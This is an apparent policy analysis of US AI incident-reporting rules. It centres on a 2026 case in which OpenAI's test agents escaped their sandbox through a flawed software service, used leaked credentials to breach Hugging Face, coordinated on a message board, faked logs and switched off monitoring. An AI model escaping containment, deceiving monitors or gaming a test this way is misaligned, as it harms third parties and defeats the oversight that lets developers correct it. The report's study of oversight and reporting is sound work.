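The 72 hours would start when the company reasonably believed that such an incident had occurred. The company would have to keep the relevant records for at least two years. If CISA heard about an unreported incident from the press or the police, it could ask the company for information, issue a subpoena if the answer was inadequate, and then refer the case to the Justice Department. CISA expected the rule to cover more than 300,000 organisations and produce more than 200,000 reports, at a total cost of about $2.6 billion over 11 years. Most small businesses would be exempt.

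None of this is in force yet, and more than four and a half years after Congress passed the act, no company has had to file a report under it. CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 for the final rule. In July 2026, SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) attributed part of the delay to a shutdown at the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent. The rule went to the White House budget office for review on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). The law firm Wiley noted in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that the text was not public and that nobody outside government knew how far CISA had changed its proposal. A law that made CAISI the receiver of AI incident reports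 could take just as long to have any effect if it left the details to a regulation.

Once the rule is in force, it should cover some important AI incidents. Information technology is one of the critical infrastructure sectors, so the largest developers would probably have to comply. A developer that lost its model weights to a foreign intelligence service would almost certainly have suffered a substantial loss of confidentiality. A power company would have to report if someone hijacked its AI agent and used it to shut down a substation.

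The rule works much less well when the AI system causes the damage, because the victim has the duty to report. Suppose a developer's agent escapes during a test and breaks into a university's research computers. The university might have to report the intrusion, but the developer probably would not, because its own systems still work and it has lost no data. CISA would then receive a report from the university, which knows less about the cause than the developer does and may not know that the intruder was an AI agent. If a terrorist used a chatbot to plan the release of a pathogen, CIRCIA would not require anyone to report it, because no computer system would have been harmed.

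### Other duties to report cyber incidents

A federal council that CIRCIA set up to survey cyber reporting rules counted more than 50 already in existence. CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), the proposed rule, describes the main ones. Federal civilian agencies must report to CISA within an hour of discovering an incident. Banks report to their regulators and nuclear plants to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Telephone companies report to the Federal Communications Commission when an attack causes a large enough outage. CISA's own list shows that pipelines, railways, airports and parts of the electricity grid must also report to CISA, so Mascellino's statement that only federal civilian agencies currently have to is too narrow.

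Two sets of rules on the list affect AI developers that sell to the government. A company whose cloud service has federal security authorisation must report suspected and confirmed security incidents to the office that runs the authorisation programme, to CISA and to the affected agency. Defence contractors must report to the Department of Defense any incidents that involve certain military information or affect their ability to provide critical support. Upcoming rules would extend a similar duty to more contractors. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish* (Starks, 2026) reported in October that those handling "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret, would have 72 hours to report a breach.

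All of these duties concern information security, so they would not require a developer to report that its model gave a federal engineer dangerously wrong instructions for a dam.

Anyone else can report a cyber incident to CISA voluntarily and request legal protection against disclosure of what they submit. CISA published an improved web form for this on 9 November 2026. According to Mascellino, users of the form indicate whether the incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat. A developer whose own agent had exceeded its limits would have to choose between hacking and an insider threat, neither of which describes the incident very well. Still, the form is probably the closest thing to a federal receiver for AI incident reports today, and a developer with an urgent cyber problem would be sensible to use it.

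### Investors, cars and medical devices

A 2023 rule from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, requires companies with publicly traded shares to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. An incident is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would want to know about it. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay. It files the disclosure with the SEC, which publishes it, so everyone learns of the incident at about the same time.

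But investors and public safety officials need different information. A break-in could expose dangerous pathogen research without noticeably affecting the profits of a company as large as Google or Microsoft. The rule also applies only when an unauthorised event puts the company's own systems or data at risk, so it would not cover a chatbot that talked several teenagers into harming themselves. Lawsuits or falling sales might still force the company to tell investors about such a case for other reasons. The rule does not apply to developers that have not sold shares to the public.

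Car makers and robotaxi operators have a reporting duty specific to automated systems. Since 2021 a National Highway Traffic Safety Administration order has required them to report crashes that happen while an automated driving system or an advanced driver-assistance system is in use, or within 30 seconds after it was in use. The 30-second window prevents a company from leaving out a crash because the software handed control back to the driver just before impact. Under the version of the order that took effect in June 2025, companies have five days to report the more serious crashes, including those in which someone dies or goes to hospital. Operators of driverless cars must also report many lesser crashes monthly. The order covers only crashes, so an operator would not have to report a robotaxi that drove through a school crossing at full speed without hitting anyone.

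Manufacturers of medical devices have perhaps the best-designed reporting duty of the group, and it applies to AI software that counts as a device, such as a program that looks for tumours in scans. As CISA summarises the rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a manufacturer must report when it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody but would be likely to cause either if it happened again. These duties apply even when the user made a mistake. Manufacturers normally have 30 days to report, or five working days if they need to act quickly to prevent a serious risk to the public.

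The malfunction clause covers near-misses, which most of the other rules don't. But in 2016 Congress removed most hospital administration software, and much record-keeping software, from the legal definition of a medical device. That very likely excludes the agent that deleted the hospital's medication lists without harming anyone, since it was used to tidy appointment records. The hospital's near-miss would then go unreported, while the same kind of failure in an infusion pump would reach the FDA.

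Federal law also requires reports of one particular misuse of AI. Online services that become aware of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit that passes the reports to the police. AI companies file these reports too, including about realistic images their users have generated. Congress could create this duty partly because the material is illegal and fairly easy to describe, whereas a model deceiving its operators is much harder to define in a statute.

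### The Action Plan's task and the May workshop

The Trump administration has treated AI incidents mainly as something to prepare for better. *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides by Raunak and Cihon (2026), quotes the relevant part of the AI Action Plan. Under the plan, the government was to add AI to the incident response doctrine and best practices that public and private organisations already follow. NIST, including CAISI, was to lead work with the AI and cybersecurity industries on standards, response frameworks, best practices and technical capabilities for incident response teams. The plan's example of such a capability is a "fly-away kit", portable equipment that a team takes to the scene of an attack.

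The instruction does not mention receiving reports. Another recommendation in the plan came a little closer by proposing an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center under the Department of Homeland Security. Banks, electricity companies and other industries already use such centers to share warnings about threats. Members choose what to share, so the center could not have required a developer to hand over a report.

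Raunak, of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, and Cihon, of CAISI, prepared the slides for a workshop on 14 May 2026 and proposed dividing AI incidents into two categories. In an "AI cybersecurity incident", someone attacks the AI system, for instance by stealing a model, poisoning its training data or slipping it hidden instructions. In an "AI-induced incident", the AI system is the source of the harm, through misuse or malfunction. Their examples of misuse include a criminal using a model to help create a biological weapon and a state running hacking operations through several accounts with an AI provider. For malfunction, they listed models that encourage delusions or self-harm, models that find unintended ways of scoring well on a task, and failures in critical infrastructure.

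The working definitions set a lower threshold for attacks than for misuse or malfunctions. An attack counts if it "actually or imminently jeopardizes" the system or its information. A misuse or malfunction counts only if it has "caused harm", and the slides suggest that NIST might limit this further to harm to national security and public safety. Someone who nearly stole a model's weights would therefore have caused an incident, but the hospital's agent might not have, because it harmed nobody. The escaped agent in the university's computers would fit both categories if it had damaged an AI system there.

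NIST planned a workstream for each category. One would update existing cybersecurity guidance for attacks on AI systems, and the other would write recommendations on responding to misuse and malfunction. Raunak and Cihon were still asking basic questions, such as whether AI incidents were any different and whether existing guidance was good enough. They started from NIST's general guide to cyber incident response, which covers preparing for an attack, dealing with it and learning from it. They also asked participants what else might be needed, but the choices they offered were guidance, standards, frameworks and best practices. Those are natural choices for a standards body, and nothing in the slides suggests that Raunak and Cihon were considering a reporting office.

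The guidance that NIST issued with the NSA and CISA in October covers part of the same subject. The control incidents it describes belong under malfunction, but it is unclear whether the agencies regard the document as a product of the second workstream. The guidance improves on the May definitions by describing near-misses. It also asks developers to notify the government, which goes further than anything in the slides.

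### The states

California law requires developers to report AI incidents and an agency to receive the reports, neither of which federal law requires. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the final vote, describes how it works.

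The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure that Biden used. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or another public safety agency, within 24 hours. That authority need not be the Office of Emergency Services, so the office might hear about the most urgent incidents two weeks after a local police department does.

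The office must provide a way for developers and members of the public to file reports, and it must review every report from a developer. It may pass reports on after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the office must also give the legislature and the governor an anonymised annual summary of the reports.

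California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow, however. It covers four situations:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

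A catastrophic risk is one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the limit to incidents with actual harm was one of the changes lawmakers made to reduce opposition. Under this limit, if a foreign government stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to tell California until someone was hurt. An agent that escaped and copied a company's customer records would also fall outside the law, unless it had deceived its developer in a way that showed a serious enough risk. Even if every developer obeyed SB 53, the state would miss many of the incidents that other developers could learn the most from.

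The New York and Illinois measures set a shorter deadline of 72 hours, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF). New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027, with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee it. Illinois lawmakers had passed SB 315, but the governor had not yet signed it when FPF wrote in mid-2026. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeated violations under the other two measures. FPF notes that the states' definitions of an incident generally depend on actual harm, as California's does.

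A developer could therefore have to report the same serious incident to three state governments, on two timetables, without having to report it to the federal government. California's lawmakers seem to have expected Congress or a federal agency to step in eventually. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's own reporting rules. Its standards for incident reporting must be at least roughly as strict as California's, but it need not require developers to send reports to the state. A developer that chose to follow the federal standard would tell the office, and would then violate California law if it failed to meet that standard.

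The words "guidance document" mean that CAISI could write voluntary guidance on incident reporting, California could designate it, and it would then bind any developer that had opted for it, without a vote in Congress. The October guidance is the most obvious candidate so far, but its request to notify the government would probably have to be much more specific about deadlines and contents to match SB 53. No binding federal rule covers the same incidents as SB 53 either, so California is unlikely to have designated anything yet.

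| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | A serious incident it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order and the proposed Commerce rule (lapsed January 2025) | Training a very large model or acquiring a very large cluster | Quarterly, under the proposal | Commerce Department | An agent that escapes and attacks another organisation |
| CIRCIA (rule not final on 10 November 2026) | Substantial cyber incident at a critical infrastructure company; ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom | CISA | A chatbot that helps someone make a pathogen |
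| SEC disclosure rule | Material cybersecurity incident at a company with publicly traded shares | Four business days after the company decides it is material | SEC and the public | Theft of model weights from a privately held developer |
| Automated-driving crash order | Crash with the system in use up to 30 seconds before | Five days for serious crashes (2025 version) | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | A robotaxi that speeds through a school crossing and hits nobody |
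| Medical device reports | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if repeated | 30 days; five working days if urgent | FDA | A hospital records agent that deletes medication lists |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident, usually with actual harm | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority | Theft of model weights before anyone is hurt |
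| New York RAISE Act (due to take effect January 2027) | Critical safety incident, usually with actual harm | 72 hours | State government | Theft of model weights before anyone is hurt |
| Illinois SB 315 (awaiting signature in mid-2026) | Critical safety incident, usually with actual harm | 72 hours | State government | Theft of model weights before anyone is hurt |

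## Whom did developers tell when serious incidents happened in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face told the FBI before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended, and told the public the next day. It also contacted some government authorities but did not name them. No law seems to have required OpenAI to notify the government, and it is unclear whether anyone told CAISI.

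### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had turned off the safeguards that normally stop them from attacking computers. It ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only intended link to the outside was a service for fetching software. The agents exploited a flaw in that service to reach the internet, then used leaked credentials and other flaws to get into Hugging Face's internal systems, apparently to find the answers to the test.

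About 1,200 agents found an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected any other customer-facing models or data.

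Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August. OpenAI published a technical report with a dated timeline, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying what the agents did between 26 June and 13 July. Mission Local reported that they agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated the problem. Most of what the public knows about when OpenAI's staff noticed what the agents were doing therefore comes from OpenAI.

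### Who knew, and when

The table combines OpenAI's dates with those from Hugging Face, the White House and state officials.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet and used leaked Hugging Face credentials | An internal OpenAI team noticed some of this at about the same time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's research network | On-call staff, who advised that the test could continue |
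| 5 to 6 July | After a crash, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the software service | OpenAI's responders; the service's maker, JFrog, which OpenAI told about the flaw |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again, through a different flaw | Apparently nobody |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion that week |
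| 16 July | Hugging Face published a disclosure and said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement | The public, but not the identity of the attacker |
| 19 July | An alert led OpenAI to agents attacking its own infrastructure | OpenAI's security staff |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced the incident | The public |
| 23 July | An official said that the president's technology adviser had received a briefing | The White House, on or before this date |
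| 24 August | Alabama announced a subpoena to OpenAI | State investigators |
| 30 September | California served its own subpoena | State investigators |

OpenAI has found no evidence that the activity on 26 May led to the July break-in, but it concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The main disagreement is about when OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* relays a Reuters report in which two people said the company realised on 16 July, after reading Hugging Face's post. OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only as a customer worried about its own data, and found the connection on 20 July. If Reuters' sources are right, OpenAI may have waited four days before telling the victim.

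OpenAI gives a more specific account. It says that on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's platform, and that Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. The name of an OpenAI server had also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. Hugging Face could contradict these details if they were false, so OpenAI's date is probably more reliable, although the company has an obvious interest in it.

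The two accounts are compatible on who told the FBI about the attack. Hugging Face had already done so when OpenAI contacted it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the attacker as an autonomous AI agent system, but the company didn't know whose system it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The FBI therefore had a report of a serious break-in several days before anyone could tell it that the attack came from a test at an American AI company.

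### What the federal government heard

An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The spokesperson apparently did not name the authorities or say when OpenAI contacted them.

The White House knew by 23 July. Rozen, a Reuters reporter, quoted an official as saying that Michael Kratsios, Trump's top technology adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation. The official did not say who briefed him or when. The briefing might have come from OpenAI before the announcement, or from an aide who had read the news coverage.

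CAISI would have been a natural office for OpenAI to call. The two already had a testing agreement, and in 2025 they worked together to fix security flaws in one of OpenAI's products within a business day. But no public statement appears to say whether OpenAI told CAISI, or whether CAISI contacted OpenAI after the announcement, though CAISI may have been one of the unnamed authorities.

The incident also came at a bad time for CAISI. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months in the job, as Representative Ro Khanna (2026) complained in a letter to Lutnick on 13 August. Fall's predecessor, Collin Burns, had held the job for four days. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head of CAISI while continuing to run the rest of NIST.

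The White House did not use the incident to create a public reporting procedure. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework that officials showed to companies in early August had no process for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before release. Axios' sources were describing public reporting, so the framework could still contain a private channel. Even some of the companies involved had to rely on memory, because officials had not let them photograph or scan the final document.

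### What the states could demand

California was the only state whose incident-reporting law for frontier AI was clearly in force, but that law did not apply either. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far from catastrophic.

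KQED gives a second reason, that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. This is less clear, because the exclusion covers only tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack. Mission Local reported that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks much like deceiving the developer's monitors. OpenAI could still have argued that this did not show a materially higher catastrophic risk, which the law also requires. Snow's office evidently did not think a report was due. OpenAI has since asked California to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

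State attorneys general used their general powers instead. Fifteen wrote to OpenAI for more information, CyberScoop reported. On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and sued on 16 November under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

In a lawsuit that has not yet been decided, Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI also pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened.

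### What a report could have changed

OpenAI's staff noticed agents getting past their limits at least three times before the break-in began on 11 July. Under the voluntary guidance that CAISI, the NSA and CISA issued in October, each case would probably count as a control incident, because nobody had told the agents to get around those limits.

The table shows how two reporting deadlines would have applied to what OpenAI's staff noticed if a law had already required developers to report control incidents to a named federal office, even when nobody was hurt. The deadlines are the 72 hours that Congress chose for cyber incidents and the 15 days that California allows.

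| What OpenAI's staff noticed | Date noticed | Report due within 72 hours | Report due within 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents using a message board and reaching the internet | About 26 May | 29 May | 10 June |
| Agents scanning the research network | 27 June | 30 June | 12 July |
| Agents in control of the software service | 5 July | 8 July | 20 July |
| Evidence connecting the agents to Hugging Face | 20 July | 23 July | 4 August |

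With a 72-hour deadline, the office would have received three reports before the break-in started. With a 15-day deadline, only the May report would have had to arrive before then. The report about the software service could have arrived on the day OpenAI told Hugging Face what its agents had done.

The May report might have been the most useful. By then, the agents had found six Hugging Face users' credentials openly available on the internet and used them to create files on the platform. The office could have told Hugging Face that someone's AI agents were exploiting leaked credentials and suggested that it look for more. On 10 July, agents found another 14 in a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site. If those were already there in late May, Hugging Face might have found them first.

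But OpenAI could only have reported what its staff understood. On 5 and 6 July, the people in charge of incident response did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. They would most likely have reported a crashed server and a flaw they had already dealt with. An official might reasonably have put that report aside, since OpenAI had removed the shared credential the agents had used and told JFrog about the flaw.

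The fixes also did not last. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents got back onto the internet the next day through a different, previously unknown flaw. To prevent this, the office would have had to persuade OpenAI to delay the tests until it understood what the agents had been doing, or have had the power to make it wait.

Better monitoring inside OpenAI would probably have done more. OpenAI estimates, in hindsight, that the system it now uses to monitor its models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But monitoring can also fail. Boone reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

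OpenAI did not know during the break-in that its agents were inside Hugging Face, so requiring developers to report incidents would not have produced a report then. Hugging Face was the only company that could have raised the alarm. A federal office that also took reports from victims might have connected the two companies sooner. By 20 July, Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. If it had found and reported the name a few days earlier, an official with a contact at OpenAI could have asked whether the server belonged to the company.

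Those days mattered because the agents were still active. On 19 July, agents running on another unreleased OpenAI model used keys left over from the earlier activity to regain administrator access to the software service. They then took control of part of the company's cloud systems and may have exposed some of its internal infrastructure to internet traffic. OpenAI stopped the tests only after this set off an alert. A phone call on 15 or 16 July might have led OpenAI to stop them sooner. But the two companies were in touch on 17 July and, by OpenAI's account, still did not make the connection, so a call from an official might not have helped without the right evidence.

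CAISI could also have helped Hugging Face investigate. In August a group of senators wrote that the company had turned to a Chinese model because American models' refusals hindered its analysis of the attack (Senator Gillibrand's office, 2026). An investigator has to ask about attack code, and a model with ordinary safeguards may refuse to answer because the question could come from an attacker. CAISI regularly works with models that have reduced safeguards. It could perhaps have asked a developer to lend one to Hugging Face for a few days, or run the analysis itself if its agreements allowed that.

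### The June order against Anthropic

The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic raises the separate question of what officials need to know before they restrict a model. The department's export control bureau had forced Anthropic to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline, a suspension the senators date to 12 June. They criticised it as part of a "black-box U.S. Government process" and argued that customers who feared losing access without warning might switch to Chinese models. As evidence, they cited the share price of a Chinese AI lab under US trade restrictions, which had roughly doubled after the suspension. That is weak evidence by itself, because share prices rise for many reasons.

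According to CyberScoop, the senators also asked what standards the administration used to judge a model's risks, what legal authority it would rely on to restrict one, and which agencies were responsible for which decisions. None of the offices they had written to immediately responded to CyberScoop's request for comment.

Whether an incident report would have helped depends on why the bureau acted. If officials were responding to a particular event, such as a user getting dangerous help from one of the models, Anthropic could have reported how it happened, how many users were involved and whether the company had fixed the problem. Officials might then have restricted one feature or one group of users and left the models online. If they were worried about the models' general capabilities, they would have needed test results, which CAISI could already supply under its agreement with Anthropic.

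An office that receives incident reports would not have made the decision in either case. Commerce could still have ordered the suspension after reading a full report from Anthropic, or it could have acted without waiting for one.

The order may also have made other developers more reluctant to tell the government about incidents. After seeing officials force a competitor's best models offline in June, they had some reason to be careful about volunteering bad news in July. There is no evidence that this influenced OpenAI, which announced its incident the day after making the connection. But a developer with a less visible problem, and no victim already talking to the FBI, might decide not to report it.

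### Was informal contact enough?

The main argument against a formal reporting system is that the government found out without one. Hugging Face went to the FBI voluntarily. OpenAI told its victim on the day it made the connection and the public a day later, sooner than a 72-hour or 15-day deadline would have required. The president's technology adviser received a briefing within two days of the announcement, and California's legislature held a hearing within three weeks. Most of the delay happened because OpenAI had not understood what its agents were doing, and a law cannot make a company report something it has not understood.

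This argument is mostly right about the days after 20 July. A legal deadline would have added little, except perhaps a fuller account and a known place to send it. OpenAI may have called the relevant authorities on the 20th, which would be as early as any reporting law could have required.

The argument is much weaker for the almost eight weeks before that. In late May, OpenAI staff noticed agents reaching the internet, and in early July they dealt with a serious compromise, but there is no public sign that any official heard about either before the break-in. The FBI learned of the attack because Hugging Face noticed it and chose to report it. A smaller company with a less capable security team might not have noticed or reported it.

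In another incident, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May. Nobody announced it, and according to Mission Local, the public learned of OpenAI's role only when Reuters reported it more than three months later. OpenAI may have told an agency privately before then, but a private report would not have informed the press or other developers.

Informal contact also leaves follow-up to chance. The FBI could investigate the break-in as a possible crime, and Kratsios could monitor the situation, but no federal office had the specific job of asking other developers whether their agents were escaping too. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days of OpenAI's announcement, though neither seems to have had a legal duty to do so.

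According to Xinhua, Bonta's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, only 27 of which it had disclosed publicly. Some of the rest may have been trivial, such as an agent opening a web page it wasn't supposed to see. But outsiders can't distinguish those from early signs of another incident like the one at Hugging Face without knowing at least roughly what happened in each.

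## What must a national receiver of incident reports do, and how much of it can CAISI do?

A national receiver has to answer a developer's call at any hour, judge how urgent the problem is, check the facts and keep the information safe. It must then bring in agencies that can act, ask the developer follow-up questions, and publish lessons for others. CAISI is good at working out what a model can do, and it could contribute something to most of the other steps. But it has nobody on duty to take calls at night, no power to demand evidence and little money to hire people. In October 2026 the White House asked a Pentagon official to design a reporting process, so the job may go elsewhere.

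Receiving a report is also different from responding to the incident. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from the agency's May workshop, includes a warning against assuming that a duty to report can replace the ability to respond. A receiver can leave most of the response to others, but it has to know who they are and how to reach them.

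### A suspected theft on a Friday night

Suppose a security engineer at a frontier developer gets an alert at 11 p.m. on a Friday. Since 8 p.m., someone using an employee's account has copied 600 gigabytes of files to a server outside the company. The files are part of the weights of an unreleased model, which total about two terabytes. The engineer blocks the transfer but doesn't know whether the intruder has another way in or took the rest of the weights on an earlier night.

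The developer can change its passwords but can't recall a copied file. A thief with all the weights could run the model on other computers and retrain it to ignore its safeguards. With less than a third of them, the thief probably couldn't run it, so the next few hours matter a great deal.

No federal rule in force would specifically require the developer to report the theft that night, and under California's law the developer could wait to report it until somebody was hurt. In this scenario, the developer wants help and calls the government anyway.

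### Answering the call

The engineer needs to reach somebody by phone or through a separate encrypted system, because an intruder may be reading the company's email. The duty officer who answers has to confirm that the caller works for the developer, write down the basic facts and know whom to wake. This takes training and a good checklist, but not much knowledge of AI. The officer also needs authority to accept the information on the government's behalf.

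A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes just over four people working 40 hours each, or about five allowing for illness and holidays. Keeping two on duty would take about ten.

CAISI's evaluators know engineers at the developers, and its 2026 agreements allow for testing in classified environments. These connections are useful, but they exist for planned tests. NIST's page for the center lists a contact for media inquiries but none for incidents. An engineer with an evaluator's mobile number might well get through on a Friday night, but only if that evaluator was available and still worked at CAISI.

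CAISI might not need its own desk to receive incident reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes how the Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, then passes each one to the right agency. An existing operations center could take AI reports too and call a CAISI evaluator when it needed one. CAISI would then need a few people on call instead of ten new staff.

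### Judging how urgent it is

By midnight the duty officer has to decide whether to wake other people. The intruder copied 600 gigabytes in three hours, so the remaining 1.4 terabytes would take another seven hours at the same speed. If there is a second way in, the intruder could have the whole model by about 6 a.m. on Saturday, and an official who read the report on Monday morning would be two days late.

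A cybersecurity analyst could work that out, but probably couldn't say how much damage the stolen model might do. CAISI may know more about that than any other civilian office. An evaluator who had tested the model could explain in one phone call that it finds and exploits software flaws without help, so electricity companies and banks would need to be warned. But this model is unreleased, so CAISI might not have seen it yet.

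The officer also needs written criteria for what counts as urgent, and the developer needs to know what to report. Wei and Heim warn that a receiver can get more reports than it can handle if the threshold is too low, and that vague rules let companies avoid reporting. They cite research on state laws that exempted thefts of encrypted data from breach notices. Companies did not report such thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. A developer with encrypted weights could use the same loophole.

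Most reports would be much less dramatic than this one. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. AI incidents may not follow the same pattern, but California's allegation that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times suggests that a receiver would have many reports to sort. CAISI has published no criteria for sorting them, and it has no authority to declare an emergency or deploy another agency's staff.

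### Checking the facts

Someone then has to find out what happened. Part of this is digital forensics: reading the access logs, tracing where the files went and looking for anything the intruder left behind. Another part is specific to AI. An evaluator can estimate what the model could do without its safeguards, and could compare it with any suspiciously similar model that later appeared online.

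CAISI already does the AI part in its evaluations, and it has some security experience too. Anthropic credited CAISI and its British counterpart with helping to strengthen the company's security, monitoring and response procedures, according to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed protecting American AI from adversaries as one of CAISI's five focus areas.

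Helping a company improve its defenses is different from investigating a break-in, and there is no public sign that CAISI employs forensic investigators. Egan and colleagues wanted CAISI to have ten information security specialists.

CAISI would also need the developer's permission to see the logs. A developer that has just lost its most valuable model has a strong reason to give permission, but it might be slower to agree if the logs also showed that its managers had ignored earlier warnings.

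### Keeping the report safe

A developer's report describes a way into the developer's network that may still be open, so the report is worth stealing. The receiver has to limit who can read it, record who does, and keep any classified details on a separate system. It needs security staff to do this and lawyers to tell the developer what the government may do with the information.

Egan and colleagues mention a frontier developer whose lawyers reportedly advised it not to work with the government on assessing weapons risks, because of possible liability and regulation. Lawyers who object to a planned test will probably object more to reporting the company's own failure. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if the law kept their reports out of court.

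Trade secret law protects some of what CAISI receives, and a cooperative research agreement would add further confidentiality. But CAISI has no published use restriction, a rule that would stop a regulator from using a company's report against that company. This matters more because CAISI belongs to the same department as the export control bureau that forced Anthropic to take two models offline in June. A developer that reported a theft to CAISI might reasonably wonder whether the bureau would hear about it within days and restrict the model.

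Congress would have to maintain any protection it created. A 2015 law that protected cybersecurity information that companies shared with the government lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Egan and colleagues found that Congress still had not renewed it a month later.

### Bringing in agencies that can act

At 1 a.m. the receiver needs to reach several organisations. The FBI can investigate the theft and seek a court order to preserve the files on the outside server. The NSA may recognise the methods of a foreign intelligence service. CISA can warn other companies that use the same software, and other frontier developers should check their networks that night in case the intruder is there too. The receiver therefore needs staff who know what each agency can do, and the authority to share the report without first asking the developer.

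CAISI has part of such a network in the TRAINS Taskforce, its group of government experts on testing. By May 2026 the group included more than ten agencies, among them the Departments of Defense and Energy and the National Institutes of Health, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *US CAISI TRAINS Taskforce Reaches 10-Agency Milestone*. But its members are evaluators and scientists, and a receiver handling a report in the middle of the night needs investigators and network defenders. A taskforce member could perhaps find the right colleague by asking around, but that would be slow.

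If the intruder used an unknown software flaw, the report should also reach Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse the White House set up in 2026 to find and fix such flaws. The White House did not name CAISI among the agencies developing it, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026).

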